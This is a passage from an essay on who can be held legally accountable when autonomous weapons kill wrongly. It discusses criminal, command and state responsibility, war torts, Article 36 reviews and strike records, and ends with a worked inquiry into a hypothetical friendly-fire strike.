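Human Rights Watch (2015) concluded that neither criminal nor civil law guarantees adequate accountability for people involved in using fully autonomous weapons. It worried, in part, that programmers, commanders and manufacturers could each blame the others.

Heller replies that involving many people may make a conviction easier, because only one of them needs to have had guilty knowledge. In his example, a weapon mistakes police uniforms for military ones and kills a group of policemen. The officer who activated it did not know it could confuse the two, but the programmer who tested it did. Heller thinks a court could convict the programmer of aiding and abetting a war crime. This would be harder than he suggests, because an accomplice must normally assist someone else's crime, and the officer did not commit one. The Rome Statute also requires an accomplice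 to act for the purpose of facilitating the crime, and a programmer who only kept quiet about a known fault may have had no such purpose.

Heller accepts that sometimes nobody will be criminally responsible because nobody had the necessary knowledge, but he says the same is true of soldiers. If wind carries a bomb aimed at a military base into a nearby neighbourhood, or dozens of civilians arrive at an ammunition depot while a missile is in flight, the person who fired is not a war criminal. He therefore thinks the objection counts against autonomous weapons only if they make such blameless errors more often than soldiers do.

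That test is fair, but nobody has the figures to apply it. Heller adds that operators cannot plead ignorance once they know a weapon has behaved unpredictably, but the next operator will know this only if somebody records the first error and tells them about it.

### Why command responsibility needs a criminal subordinate

Article 28 makes a military commander criminally responsible for crimes committed by forces under their effective control if the crimes resulted from the commander's failure to control those forces properly. The commander must have known about the crimes, or should have known, and must have failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or repress them or to report them for investigation. Civilian superiors are liable only if they knew about the crimes or consciously disregarded information that clearly pointed to them.

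Article 28 allows a court to convict a commander who "should have known" about a crime, which is a much lower standard than intent, but it requires that a subordinate committed the crime. A weapon cannot act with criminal intent, so it cannot commit a crime that its commander failed to prevent, and the commander cannot punish it afterwards. A court can therefore convict a commander who carelessly failed to stop soldiers from murdering prisoners, but not one who carelessly launched a weapon that killed prisoners, if nobody involved acted with intent, knowledge or recklessness.

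Some scholars would extend command responsibility to cover this case. Crootof opposes making negligence a crime here, because punishment is hard to justify without moral guilt. The doctrine would also be hard to apply. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that commanders have reason to know of a crime only if they receive information alarming enough to justify further inquiry. Human Rights Watch asked whether an unlawful act by one robot would put commanders on notice about that robot alone or about every robot of the same model. If the robots have identical software, it should put commanders on notice about all of them, because each would respond to the same sensor reading in the same way.

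Command responsibility still applies to the people who use the weapon. If a launch crew deliberately sent it to kill soldiers who had surrendered, a commander who knew and did nothing would be liable. Prosecutors would not have to name the guilty crew member. The same tribunal held in its 2006 trial judgment of Naser Orić that they need only show that the perpetrators belonged to a unit under the superior's control. Heller concludes that autonomous weapons create a special gap in command responsibility only if somebody is guilty, nobody can identify that person, and the person's group is outside any military or civilian chain of command. He finds no significant difference between soldiers and autonomous weapons in criminal responsibility, and no reason to ban the weapons on that ground.

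His argument refutes the claim that these weapons will let many war criminals escape, but it does not help the crane driver's family, because there may be no criminal for them to accuse.

### Making the state pay

A state can be responsible for a strike even if no individual is guilty. Under international law, it is responsible if the strike is attributable to it and breaches one of its obligations. The conduct of a state's armed forces is attributable to the state, and Crootof argues that this includes what their autonomous weapons do. An inquiry might find that the armed forces launched the weapon in variant D without taking feasible precautions, even though no single officer knew enough to be convicted. The state would then owe full reparation, which can mean restoring what it damaged, paying compensation, or acknowledging the breach and apologising.

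Crootof thinks the growth of international criminal law has led people to overlook this route. They now call almost any terrible event in war a war crime, which implies there must be a villain. In a 2016 article, she proposes the term "war torts" for serious violations of the law of war that make a state responsible, by analogy with the part of domestic law that compensates people for accidents.

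She would hold states strictly liable for their autonomous weapons, so that victims would not have to prove carelessness. Domestic law often treats people who keep dangerous animals this way. One of her reasons is that it would be nearly impossible to show who, from programmer to operator, had been careless. Another is that making states pay for every violation would give them an incentive to use the weapons less, in addition to the incentive to use them carefully that they would have if they paid only for carelessness.

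Under the 2016 proposal, compensation still requires a violation of the law of war. If everyone took proper precautions and the weapon hit the crane anyway, there may have been no violation. Crootof (2022), in *War Torts*, an article with the same main title, would make states pay for civilian harm from lawful acts too, which would clearly cover the crane driver.

States have sometimes paid without accepting blame. After the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, Iran took the United States to the International Court of Justice. The United States agreed in 1996 to pay the victims' families $61.8 million, but never admitted fault. Crootof infers that governments object more to moral blame than to paying, and might accept a system that separated the two. But a government that pays voluntarily also decides whom to pay and how much, and it would lose that control under the system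 she proposes.

Enforcement would also be difficult. When Crootof wrote in 2016, only 72 of the 193 UN member states accepted the International Court of Justice's compulsory jurisdiction, and China, France, Russia and the United States were not among them. She suggests a specialised tribunal in which independent representatives could sue on behalf of victims. Governments seem unlikely to create one soon, since they could not agree in Geneva to "negotiate" rules on these weapons.

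### Looking for gaps before the weapon is used

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Digital Watch's *Article 36 reviews and emerging technologies* (2018), a report on a meeting in Geneva, describes efforts to combine legal and technical expertise in these reviews. Reviewing an autonomous weapon requires both, because a lawyer can list the facts that would make a strike unlawful and an engineer can identify which of those facts the sensors would miss.

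This comparison would immediately show the reviewers that the radar-hunting weapon cannot recognise surrender. It should also lead them to ask which civilian vehicles have tall upright structures. They could then approve the weapon only for places where neither problem is likely to arise, or require a rule that it hold fire near people.

Legal reviewers and safety testers could both easily miss Variant C, even though armies have always captured each other's equipment. Article 36 concerns whether using the weapon would be lawful, and the law of war barely covers strikes on a commander's own troops. Legal reviewers who kept strictly to their task might leave captured radars to the safety testers, who might assume the lawyers had dealt with them.

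Under Article 36, a state reviews its own weapons and does not have to publish the result. The reviewers consider how the armed forces expect to use a weapon, but they cannot examine every later mission.

Software can also change after the review. A 2026 article on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, raises the question of whether a system that recommends targets needs another review when its developers update, retrain or replace the underlying model. It calls for the Australian Department of Defence to publish a rule on this, and notes that a supplier can change while doctrine is still being written, as when the US government ended its contract with the AI company Anthropic in February 2026. The same question arises for weapons. Engineers might retrain the classifier in variant D with pictures of cranes and, without noticing, change how it responds to fire engines,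 so that the earlier review no longer describes the weapon accurately.

### Evidence when nobody was watching

If a soldier shoots the wrong person, investigators can question the soldier and anyone who was nearby. After a strike by an unsupervised weapon, they need records of at least four things:

- *The order*, with the briefings and messages around it, which show what the commander wanted and knew.
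- *The settings*, meaning the exact protocol and software version, who chose each value, and when.
- *The sensor record*, including the images and the scores that the software gave them.
- *The default action*, meaning whether the weapon detected a gap and what it then did.

The crew can store the order and settings before launch. If the commander had signed an advance control directive, that document would also show which risks they had accepted. The sensor record is much harder to keep, because a loitering weapon destroys itself when it strikes and cannot transmit while the enemy is jamming it. Engineers could add a crash-proof recorder, but the recorder would add weight, and the enemy might find it first. Without a recording, investigators can show similar vehicles to an identical weapon, but they learn only what the lost weapon would probably have done.

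Good records can make a strike by a machine easier to reconstruct than one by a person. Lukas Filler, in the DKI APCSS chapter on responsibility, notes that human decisions under stress are also opaque, while a system can record the information it processed and the options it rejected. He distinguishes *traceability*, being able to reconstruct how a system reached an output, from *accountability*, which requires a person to answer for the result. An audit trail provides evidence for holding a commander to account, but does not excuse the commander. Filler wants logs to be tamper-resistant and armed forces to be able to trace every design compromise and accepted risk to an identifiable person.

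If records became this good, they would weaken one of Crootof's arguments for strict liability, that nobody could prove who had been careless. But the armed force usually controls the evidence and may not want to hand over records that incriminate its own officers. Crootof notes that prosecutions for command responsibility already often depend on a state's cooperation and its internal military documents.

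Filler also gives the example of a US Navy captain who is asleep in her cabin when her ship has a negligent collision. The Navy relieves her of command because she is responsible for building a crew that can act properly without her. This professional penalty does not depend on the criminal intent that Article 30 requires, and it may be the most realistic penalty for many careless launches.

Investigators still need a standard for judging the commander's conduct, and The Cove's article argues that published Australian doctrine does not yet set one for a commander who authorises a strike on an AI system's recommendation. In its example, an officer has ninety seconds to approve a target that an ally's system has recommended with a confidence of 0.94, and has to invent a procedure on the spot. The article proposes that units record each such strike, including the model, its confidence, the checks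 people made and any doubts about the training data. Senior commanders would compare these records across units, which could reveal a repeated error that each unit had taken for an isolated accident.

The commander in the radar hunt never sees a recommendation, so the crew would have to make most of that record at launch. The record should include the confidence threshold, the classifier's known weaknesses and the latest information about who was in the area, in place of the confidence score for a particular truck.

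### An inquiry into variant C

Suppose the crew launched the weapon at noon. At 12:50 friendly infantry captured an enemy radar, and at 13:20 the weapon struck it as the soldiers drove it back, killing three of them. Investigators recovered a working recorder from the wreckage.

The record shows that the software gave the truck a score of 97 per cent as a radar vehicle, above the threshold of 90. The truck was inside the search area, forty minutes remained, and the estimate of civilian harm was zero. The weapon did not take a default action because it did not detect a gap in its protocol. The protocol on the recorder matches the crew's copy, and engineers get the same score when they run the images through the same software. The investigators conclude that the weapon worked as its designers intended. The strike happened because everyone had assumed that any radar in the area would belong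 to the enemy.

This establishes the cause but not whether anyone was at fault, so the investigators turn to the headquarters' records. At 11:30 the infantry had reported a plan to seize a radar site. A duty officer wrote this down but did not tell the launch crew. The crew knew from their manual that the weapon could not recognise captured vehicles, but the duty officer had never read it, so nobody knew about both the raid and the weapon's weakness.

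A criminal court cannot combine what several people knew into one guilty mind. Nobody here intended the deaths, knew that they would occur or consciously accepted the risk. The rules on war crimes also barely protect a force's own soldiers. Article 28 does not apply because no subordinate committed a crime. The dead soldiers served the state that launched the weapon, so no other state can claim reparation for them. If they had been allied troops, their government could have made a claim, but it would still have had to identify a breach.

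The inquiry can still find negligence. Under the ICRC's commentary, failing to take precautions, particularly failing to seek precise information, is culpable negligence that deserves at least disciplinary punishment. By that standard, the duty officer should have passed on the report and the crew should have asked where friendly troops were going. The commander is also at fault if nobody at headquarters had the job of comparing launches with the infantry's plans. The inquiry could recommend discipline for all of them, compensation for the families, and a rule that no crew may launch until someone has made that comparison.

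The finding would change if the other records showed something different:

| What people knew before launch | Likely finding |
|---|---|
| Nobody could have known that the infantry would capture a radar | No individual at fault; compensation and new procedures |
| The duty officer knew about the raid but did not tell the crew | Negligence; discipline |
| The commander knew about the raid and the weapon's weakness, and launched anyway | Recklessness; possibly manslaughter under national law |
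| The commander launched the weapon in order to kill the infantry | Murder under national law |

The weapon's recorder would contain the same data in all four cases. Without the headquarters' messages, investigators could not tell an accident from a murder, even with a perfect sensor record.
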